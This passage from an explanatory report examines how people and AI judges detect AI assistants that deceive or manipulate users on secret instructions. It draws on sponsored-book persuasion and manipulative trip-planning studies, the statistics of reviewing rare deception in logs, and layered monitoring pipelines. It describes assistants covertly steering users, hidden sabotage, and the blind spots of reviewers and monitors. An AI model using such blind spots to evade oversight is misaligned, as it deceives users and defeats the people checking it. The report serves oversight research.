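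The monitor also saw a reference answer for each question, which the annotators apparently didn't. Newer models agreed with the monitor less often than the annotators did. Three of these models applied the same instructions to another sample of 600 responses and agreed with the monitor 70%, 80% and 82% of the time. They tended to label fewer responses deceptive. Without independent labels, we can't tell whether the newer models missed deception that the people and the monitor noticed, or whether the people and the monitor labeled responses deceptive too readily.

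Other researchers use human labels to choose the judge. For *SWE-DeceptionBench*, researchers tested three candidates on 100 responses and chose Kimi-K2.6, which agreed with the human labels 94% of the time. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) instead set a minimum standard. To pass, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 with the human consensus on two sets of 30 items, and no more than 15% of its accusations rejected by people. Only GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed.

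A judge's instructions also affect the deception rate it measures. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one model's rate was 23.5% with one set of instructions and 30.0% with another. The judge agreed better with a human annotator when it used the instructions that gave the higher rate, particularly about lies of omission.

These checks catch judges that are careless or misunderstand the definition, but they can also reject a judge for being more accurate than the people. Suppose 100 of 200 conversations are deceptive. In 70 of these the assistant makes an odd request, and in the other 30 it recommends a harmful link that looks ordinary. The annotators catch all the requests, miss all the links and accuse no honest assistant. One AI judge gives the same answers, while another also catches the links.

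| | Truly right | Agrees with people | Accusations people reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that misses the links | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Judge that catches the links | 100% | 85% | 30% |

The perfect judge comes second, and 30% of its accusations are rejected, twice the limit set in *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives*. Researchers who chose a judge by its agreement with people would keep the one that misses every harmful link and report that it matched people perfectly. This risk is realistic because Xu and colleagues' raters missed the same kind of link. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by AI models, acknowledges that an AI judge may miss new or subtle tactics even after human experts have validated it.

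Researchers can make agreement look even higher by leaving out the difficult cases. Jiang and colleagues had two people label 300 replies, then compared the AI labels with theirs only on the 252 where the two people agreed, and found a 96% match. On a disputed yes-or-no label, any AI verdict agrees with one person and contradicts the other, so including the 48 disputed replies would bring average agreement with a single annotator down to roughly 89%. The excluded replies are probably the ones where a second opinion would be most useful.

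Human labels are less risky when annotators have more information than someone who reads only the finished conversation. In the study that required a kappa of 0.70, annotators received the relevant policy facts along with the dialogue, so they could check the assistant's claims. Asad and colleagues showed their annotators the model's reasoning.

A more direct safeguard is to check every conversation that the judge flagged and the people cleared against the secret instructions and the record of what the assistant did. In the example above, that means checking 30 conversations, and opening the links would show that the judge was right about all of them.

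## What users notice when nobody asks them to look

Raters in a detection study know that some of the assistants may be deceptive, so they have reason to check details such as where a link leads. Most users have no reason to be suspicious. A customer who asks a shop's assistant about a laptop battery is thinking about the battery. To find out what users notice without being warned, researchers have people use an assistant with a hidden aim and either question them only afterwards or give them a way to report problems and see whether they use it.

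Each of these experiments measures one or more of three responses. Noticing means realising that an assistant is pushing something or keeps getting things wrong. Distrust means becoming less willing to rely on it. Resistance means not doing what it is steering people towards. A customer might notice that the assistant is pushing repairs and book one anyway, or might notice nothing and decline because a repair costs too much.

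### Book buyers and a biased assistant

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The researchers secretly marked a random fifth of the books on display as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page that put the sponsored books first. The rest talked to an assistant running on one of five AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

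For one group, the assistant listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally. For three other groups, it tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored book. With one of these groups it did this without saying so, with another it included a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and with the third it was instructed to be too subtle for anyone to notice.

After choosing, participants answered "Did you notice any bias in the AI shopping assistant recommendations?" (or in the search interface's recommendations). Those who said yes then ticked the books they thought it had favoured. Each person's detection score was the share of ticked books that were sponsored, and anyone who said no scored zero.

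| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed bias | Ticked books that were sponsored | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral assistant, sponsored book first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Persuading assistant, nothing disclosed | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Persuading assistant, warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
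| Persuading assistant, told to be subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. The search page therefore had little or no effect, while undisclosed persuasion roughly tripled that rate. The detection score in the undisclosed persuasion group was low (17.9%) almost entirely because of people who said they had noticed nothing. Those who did notice usually knew which books the assistant was promoting.

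Some people who said yes had probably noticed nothing. The search page's users ticked sponsored books 24.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random ticks. The neutral assistant can therefore serve as a rough control, though an imperfect one because it put the sponsored book first. Treating its 10.7% as a false-alarm rate and the persuading assistant's 22.3% as a hit rate gives a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about 1.0. Bond and DePaulo's average hit and false-alarm rates for people judging other people's lies give a d′ of about 0.20 and a c of about 0.18.

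The book buyers were very reluctant to say anything was wrong. They don't seem to have been unusually bad at telling the two assistants apart, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. If they had been just as sensitive but had not leaned towards either answer, about 60% would have reported bias in the persuading assistant and 40% in the neutral one.

The wording may also have reduced the number of people who reported bias. Even among people who had received a warning and seen the labels, 60% said they had noticed no bias. Salvi and colleagues suggest that these people noticed the labels but didn't connect them to the assistant's arguments. Or they may not have counted a declared advertisement as bias. If so, some people in the other groups may have noticed the assistant's enthusiasm and thought it normal for a shop.

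The conversations contained clues. When it wasn't instructed to be subtle, the persuading assistant wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others. It was also 55 percentage points more likely to include a caveat or lukewarm remark about an unsponsored book than about a sponsored one. It rarely invented facts. A rater comparing the descriptions could see the imbalance, but someone looking for a good novel reads them to learn about the books and may miss it.

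### Why more people noticed in an earlier experiment

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier shopping experiment in which most people noticed the steering. The 528 participants, all in the United Kingdom, discussed two Haruki Murakami novels with a GPT-4 assistant for ten minutes and then said which they would buy. The assistant had secret instructions to steer them subtly towards one of the novels. When the researchers asked whether it "was trying to influence your choice towards a particular book", 61% said yes, and 96% of those named the right book. Someone guessing would name the right book half the time, so few of them can have been guessing.

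Several differences could explain why 61% noticed here and only 15% to 22% noticed undisclosed persuasion in the later study. Participants here read that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books over others, which was a strong hint. They had only two books to compare, and the assistant named the one it was promoting about 15 times and the other about 9. They could also earn a £2 bonus for a correct answer about the steering. The hint can't explain the whole gap, because only 40% of the later study's participants noticed bias even with a warning and labels.

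The steering had a significant effect on participants' choices whether or not they had noticed it. Reversing its direction would have changed the choice of about 36% of participants. Werner and colleagues found some evidence that the effect was weaker among those who had noticed (p = 0.09), but this difference is hard to interpret because a person who likes the recommended book has less reason to feel pushed.

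### Flagging manipulation during a conversation

Questions asked after a conversation depend on memory. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) instead let 150 people click a small flag on any message that seemed manipulative as soon as it arrived. Participants used an assistant running on GPT-4o to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation.

The assistant had instructions to manipulate in 10 of its 28 turns. It used each of five tactics once per task: flattering the user, favouring a brand, claiming human memories or sensations, slipping in a topic nobody had raised, and giving harmful advice. For example, it warmly recommended a Paris hotel that cost more and had a lower rating than one nearby.

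Of the 150 participants, 120 (80%) flagged none of the ten scripted turns. Some of those turns may not have contained the manipulation the script called for. Two of the researchers read a random sample of 150 turns without knowing which were scripted. Each found manipulation in 45 of the sample's 51 scripted turns, and both found it in 40. One or two of the ten scripted turns in a typical conversation may therefore have been harmless, but that is too few to explain why most people flagged none.

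A better explanation is that much of the manipulation was mild. The script for flattery suggested a compliment like "that's a really smart way to approach it", and one of the harmful suggestions was to indulge in rich food on holiday. The researchers were looking for manipulation with a list of definitions beside them, while a participant could see the same compliment and find nothing worth reporting. Flagging a message also took effort and earned nothing, so the number of flags depends as much on participants' willingness to report as on what they noticed. However, the option to flag also hinted that some messages might deserve it.

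Four of the five groups also had help from an animated dog beside the chat. Two groups read a briefing on the five tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. For two other groups, whenever a separate AI model detected a tactic, the dog barked, named the tactic and invited the user to think again.

| Group (30 people each) | Scripted turns flagged | Steered suggestions followed |
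|---|---|---|
| No help | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing and writing an example | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Warnings that users could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Warnings that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the warnings that users could dismiss reduced compliance by more than chance could easily explain. No kind of help clearly increased flagging, though groups of 30 are too small to rule out small or moderate effects. People may also have seen no point in flagging a message that the dog had already barked at.

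When asked afterwards how present manipulative tactics had been, people who could dismiss the warnings gave an average rating of 3.1 on a seven-point scale, no higher than the 3.5 from people who had received no help. This is hard to explain, since warnings had appeared at about nine of the ten scripted turns. People may have discounted them because they also appeared at about four of the 18 ordinary turns.

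Even so, only 13% of them chose the overpriced hotel, compared with 50% of the people without help. Perhaps a warning can prompt someone to check a hotel's rating without convincing them that the assistant is manipulative. Poonsiriwong and colleagues measured compliance only for steered suggestions, so the result doesn't show whether the warnings also made people less likely to follow good advice.

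### An assistant that was always wrong

To test whether people learn to resist an assistant that keeps misleading them, Jones and colleagues used reasoning questions with right answers, unlike the book choices in the shopping studies. On the first four questions, GPT-4.5 always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth and last question, it always disagreed with the participant.

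In one experiment, the last question was one the participant had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, so both kinds of assistant had to argue for a false answer. Participants who had been told the correct answer after each conversation gave in to the previously accurate assistant 67% of the time and to the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Participants who had not been told gave in 38% and 48% of the time, respectively.

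The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that people prefer a bad adviser, but nor does it suggest that they had learned to avoid one. Feedback taught people to tell the two assistants apart, but it also made them trust the accurate one more, even when it was wrong. With feedback, 67% abandoned a correct answer because a previously accurate assistant told them to, compared with 38% without feedback. An assistant that was honest until an important moment could benefit from the same trust.

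Two similar experiments show how closely opinions of the assistant matched behaviour. In both, the last question was one that participants were unsure about. Participants rated, on seven-point scales, how often the assistant had said incorrect things and how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life.

| | Feedback: always right | Feedback: always wrong | No feedback: always right | No feedback: always wrong |
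|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often it was incorrect | 3.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Would follow it in real life | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Gave in on the last question | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |

Here "always right" and "always wrong" refer to the assistants' answers to the first four questions. Without feedback, people noticed that the bad assistant made more mistakes than the good one. They were slightly less willing to rely on it, though that difference could be due to chance, and they gave in to it as often as they did to the good one.

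With feedback, participants noticed more errors, trusted the assistant less and gave in to it less often. Even then, 61% gave in after just seeing it get four questions wrong. Some of that was ordinary indecision, since people this unsure would be expected to switch answers about 40% of the time by chance.

### How noticing, distrusting and resisting come apart

People can notice an assistant's bias and still go along with it for reasons other than being fooled. In the eBook study, a warning and labels raised the share of people who noticed bias from 22% to 40%, but the share choosing a sponsored book fell only from 61% to 55%, which could be chance. The sponsored books were selected at random, so they were probably as good as the others.

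Salvi and colleagues also let people exchange their chosen book for a dollar, then revealed the experiment's purpose and offered the exchange again. Of roughly 152 people who had first kept their book after undisclosed persuasion, only 26 took the money once they knew about the sales pitch; the rest still wanted the book. Following an assistant's advice is a sign of failure only when the advice is bad for the user, as with the overpriced hotel.

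Group averages can also make noticing seem less related to resisting than it is. In the Paris and presentation tasks, people flagged the assistant's claims to human memories and sensations most often (14%), but followed 73% of the suggestions that came with them. Those who flagged the messages could be the same people who declined the suggestions. The Murakami experiment is better evidence because it measured noticing and choice in the same people.

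In the barking dog case, people seem to have resisted without noticing anything wrong, if their flags and ratings can be trusted. Distrust can also protect people who have misunderstood the problem. Participants who received feedback relied less on the always-wrong assistant, even though they couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or had been told to mislead them.

In other circumstances, distrust and resistance rise together. When Smith and colleagues labeled manipulative messages, people's beliefs moved less, and they rated the advice as more biased and the assistant as less reliable and less well-intentioned. The labels told users the hidden aim, so these results don't show what users would have worked out alone. In an early trial, one user said of the assistant, "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". A yes-or-no question about bias would count that user as having noticed, just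 like someone who could name the aim.

The presence of familiar manipulative tactics also doesn't show how much a conversation influenced someone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. Some versions of the assistant had a hidden incentive, which was either benign or harmful, such as promoting spending. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

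Shen and colleagues then applied four existing automated methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to the conversations. The scores did not correlate with how much people's beliefs had changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5. A conversation that looks harmless may change a user's mind more than one full of obvious flattery. In the eBook study, the tactics most closely associated with choosing a sponsored book were caveats about the alternatives and flat descriptions of them, which are probably harder to notice than lavish praise.

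## From a study score to real review of conversations

People judged 77.8% of Hidden Agenda transcripts correctly. For a company to conclude from this that its own staff would catch about 78% of deceptive assistants, somebody would have to read the conversations, and staff would have to do as well when deception is rare as the raters did when two-thirds of the transcripts were deceptive. Staff would also need similar information and time, and the deception would have to resemble what the raters saw. Differences from the study make real reviewers worse than the raters in some ways and better in others.

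### When one conversation in a thousand is deceptive

If 1,000 of a million conversations were deceptive, reviewers with a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 22% would catch 780 of them. The Hidden Agenda score would correspond to these rates if raters were equally accurate on deceptive transcripts and controls. The reviewers would also flag 22% of the 999,000 honest conversations, which is 219,780, so only about 1 flag in 280 would be right.

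The general rule is

odds that a flag is right = (deceptive ÷ honest conversations) × (hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

which here gives

(1 ÷ 999) × (0.78 ÷ 0.22) ≈ 1 ÷ 282

A flag from these reviewers multiplies the odds of deception by about 3.5. In a study where two-thirds of the transcripts are deceptive, 88% of flags are right. If only one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, nearly all flags are wrong. At that rate, reviewers who were right 56% of the time, like the second group of SHADE-Arena raters, would do little better than flagging at random, with about 1 flag in 790 right instead of 1 in 1,000.

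The company can reduce false flags by having a second person read every flagged conversation, or by telling reviewers to flag only when the evidence is strong. The table shows both options, assuming that reviewers' mistakes are unrelated and that how suspicious conversations seem to reviewers follows the bell curves of signal detection theory.

| Review | Deceptive caught | Deceptive missed | Honest wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
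|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 780 | 220 | 219,780 | 1 in 283 |
| Second reviewer rereads the flags | 608 | 392 | 48,352 | 1 in 80 |
| Third reviewer rereads what is left | 475 | 525 | 10,637 | 1 in 23 |
| One reviewer, false alarms cut to 5% | 460 | 540 | 49,950 | 1 in 110 |
| One reviewer, false alarms cut to 1% | 217 | 783 | 9,990 | 1 in 47 |

Adding a second reviewer works better than making the threshold stricter. It leaves about as many false flags as the 5% threshold but catches 148 more deceptive conversations, because it adds a fresh judgement instead of just making the first reviewer more cautious. Still, most flags would be right only after six rounds of review, and by then reviewers would have missed 775 of the 1,000 deceptive conversations.

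Real second reviewers would probably clear fewer false flags than the table suggests. Xu and colleagues' raters often misjudged the same transcripts, and an honest assistant that seems pushy to one person will probably seem pushy to another. If the second reviewer agreed with half of the false flags, about 110,000 of them would remain.

Reading every conversation is also slow. Xu and colleagues' raters averaged about three minutes an item. At that speed, reading a million conversations would take 50,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 28 people. Rereading the flagged conversations would add 11,000 hours.

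### Rare targets are easier to miss

These figures assume that reviewers keep their 78% hit rate when they rarely see a deceptive conversation. Research on visual search gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In these experiments, people say whether a target is present, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on rarity, by Wolfe and colleagues. When they cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

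Later experiments found the same effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and images of skin lesions. When targets appear in 10% or fewer of trials, untrained people can miss 40% or more of them, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which trained radiologists and American airport screeners were also susceptible to the effect.

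People who seldom see a target may come to want more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse the effect as this kind of threshold shift in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* suggests that, in some circumstances, people may also get used to answering "no" and do it too quickly. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention.

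The cause matters because a higher threshold would at least reduce false alarms. Suppose our reviewers became cautious enough to miss half of the deceptive conversations, but could still tell deceptive from honest ones equally well. Their false-alarm rate would fall from 22% to about 6%. They would catch 500 deceptive conversations instead of 780, and wrongly flag about 61,000 honest ones instead of 219,780. Reviewers who missed deception because their minds wandered would be no better at judging what they flagged.

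The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce it, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that worked was short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms. Other researchers have since reported some success with motivation and with false feedback.

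A company could try something similar by slipping known deceptive transcripts into its reviewers' queue, which would also show managers how many the reviewers were missing. But it may not be the best use of reviewers' time, since *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

Long sessions could cause further misses, because people get worse at detecting things during a long watch. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. Xu and colleagues' raters worked for less than an hour on a mixture of tasks, whereas an employee might read similar logs all day. In Loth and colleagues' experiment on AI-written news, accuracy declined after about 30 articles, though few participants read that many.

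None of the visual search experiments used transcripts, so we can't use them to estimate how much rarity would affect someone reading a conversation. A weapon is either in the bag or not, but "suspicious" is a vague category, and reviewers who seldom see a serious case may begin to flag milder ones. This effect, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change, would raise false alarms rather than lower them. Either way, a hit rate measured on a set that is two-thirds deceptive may not hold in a queue where deception is rare.

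### What real reviewers can see

Reviewers inside a company can have much better evidence than the raters did. They may be able to read the assistant's written reasoning, which Xu and colleagues hid from their raters, although the researchers caution that this reasoning may not accurately reflect what the model is doing. Reviewers can also check an agent's account of its work against the system's logs. For example, if an agent says it paid an approved supplier, they can check the payment record to see where the money went.

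Reviewers can also question the assistant, or rerun the user's request with different instructions. Suppose a laptop assistant says the battery is glued in, but only when it is instructed to sell repairs. Comparing the responses would reveal a problem that no single transcript would show.

Access to an assistant's other conversations may help most. Suppose the million conversations come from 1,000 assistants with 1,000 conversations each, and one assistant is deceptive in all of its conversations. There are still 1,000 deceptive conversations in the million, but the company now has to judge only 1,000 assistants correctly, rather than a million conversations.

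The company could read 20 conversations from each assistant, or 20,000 in total instead of a million, and investigate any assistant that gets at least 13 flags. With the same 78% and 22% rates, the deceptive assistant would get 15.6 flags on average and an honest one 4.4. The company would have a 95% chance of catching the deceptive assistant and about a 4% chance of accusing even one of the 999 honest ones.

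This works only if reviewers' mistakes vary from one conversation to the next. If the assistant always recommends the same harmful link and reviewers always mistake it for an ordinary one, reading 20 conversations is no better than reading one. Reading more conversations also wouldn't help with a model that deceives only once, at an important moment.

Real reviewers may not get the warning that raters had. An employee who reads logs to find rude or unhelpful answers is more like the book buyers, most of whom didn't notice that their assistant was pushing sponsored titles. An automated alert warns the reviewer, but only if the monitoring system detects something first.

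### Older models following instructions

The transcripts behind these scores are old by AI standards. Hidden Agenda and Web of Lies come from tests that Google DeepMind described in 2024, and SHADE-Arena dates from 2025. In all three, the assistants were carrying out secret instructions.

Instructed deception is the right thing to study for detecting hidden commercial or criminal aims. A shop that secretly tells its assistant to sell repairs creates the same situation as the researchers did, and so does a criminal who sets up a tutor to spread malicious links. Transcripts of instructed deception therefore provide a relevant baseline, though a newer model would probably pursue such aims more skilfully.

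The transcripts are much weaker evidence about a model with aims of its own, which could choose when to act and hide its actions among more work than anyone could check. Shi and colleagues argue that AI systems are producing longer, more complex and more strategically optimised outputs, and that the human reviewer is "fast becoming the weak link".

Researchers choose difficult transcripts, so both people and AI models score lower than they would on a mix of ordinary misconduct. Shi and colleagues accepted a collection only if a screening model scored below 70% on it. They rejected a test of hidden backdoors in code, on which the model scored 95.8%, and a test of models gaming their rewards, on which it scored 96%.

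One collection they accepted, Liar's Bench, contains lies and honest answers by AI models. On 371 test items, the majority vote of unaided raters was right 46.9% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 46.6% of the time. These scores show that some lies fool both people and a capable model, but a company can't use the scores to work out what share of the lies in its own logs are that hard to detect.

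### How OpenAI uses human reviewers

OpenAI has described a system in which people come last. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains how the company monitors its own models during training and testing, rather than how it checks customers' conversations:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step.
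2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
4. Unless these teams can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity.

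In August 2026, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above a certain capability level used tools. It estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By October, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), four automated layers came before the human response: activation probes, a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation.

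Suppose an automated monitor first screens our million conversations, catching 90% of the deceptive ones and flagging 1% of the honest ones. People would then receive 10,890 conversations, of which 900, or about 1 in 12, would be deceptive. With a 78% hit rate and a 22% false-alarm rate, they would confirm 702 of the deceptive conversations and wrongly confirm about 2,200 honest ones, so about 1 in 4 of the confirmed conversations would actually be deceptive. At three minutes per conversation, the reading would take about 545 hours instead of 50,000.

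Even after this screening, only 8% of the queue would be deceptive, which is within the range where people in visual search experiments miss many targets. The 100 deceptive conversations the monitor missed would never reach a person.

OpenAI's pausing rule reduces the harm from human uncertainty. In a yes-or-no study, a rater who can't decide may answer "no" and miss the deception, but under this rule an undecided team is expected to pause the activity. The dangerous mistake is to wrongly conclude that an alert is false. The August post doesn't report how many alerts the teams receive or how often they make this mistake.

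People who check a machine's verdict can also judge less independently. On questions that Claude Sonnet 4.6 got wrong, the majority vote of Shi and colleagues' unaided raters was right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for raters who saw possible answers suggested by Sonnet. In a test of whether AI agents' plans were safe, unaided majorities recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans, while majorities with two kinds of AI help recognised 81.2% and 84.9%. The researchers can't show that they assigned people to these groups at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

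A reviewer who would otherwise have spotted a problem could miss it after reading an AI investigator's report that the alert is harmless. Shi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found without its verdict. A company could show reviewers the logs first and the investigator's conclusion afterwards.

### What the EU AI Act requires

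Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

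The article doesn't require anyone to read transcripts, and it doesn't set a minimum hit rate. Its most specific rule concerns systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have checked it separately.

These duties don't apply yet. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including AI used in recruitment and credit scoring. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The original dates were a year or more earlier, so older guides to the Act may be wrong.

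Many of the assistants in this research would fall outside Article 14. An assistant that sells laptops isn't normally a high-risk system, even if it lies about their batteries. A recruitment system would be covered, and its provider might cite a human baseline as evidence that overseers can notice when it goes wrong. That evidence would be much more convincing if the people in the study had worked the same hours as the real overseers, with the same screens and records.

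### Two readings of a weak baseline

A score such as 44% on SHADE-Arena can reasonably be read as evidence that human review is inadequate when a company's safeguard is people reading conversations. If a firm tells customers that staff regularly check a sample of its logs, and those staff have only the visible text and a few minutes for each conversation, the raters' results are close to a direct test of that safeguard. The results suggest that staff would miss much of the sabotage hidden in routine work, and because deception is rare, most of their flags would be wrong.

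The other interpretation is that nobody meant people reading transcripts unaided to be the safeguard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several layers of protection, including alignment tests, close monitoring when staff use the models, and sandboxes that contain the models during research. People in such a system investigate particular alerts with far more evidence than a transcript. Raters' three-minute judgments are therefore little evidence of how well these investigators perform.

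This defence is reasonable, but human judgement still matters. Shi and colleagues note that developers use human judgements to train models and to design measures against harmful behaviour, so the automated layers can miss what people miss. A company that says its safeguard is the whole system still has to show that the system works, including the part where a person decides whether an alert is false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* accepts a burden of this kind by saying that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for that documentation cover how a company investigates misaligned behaviour.
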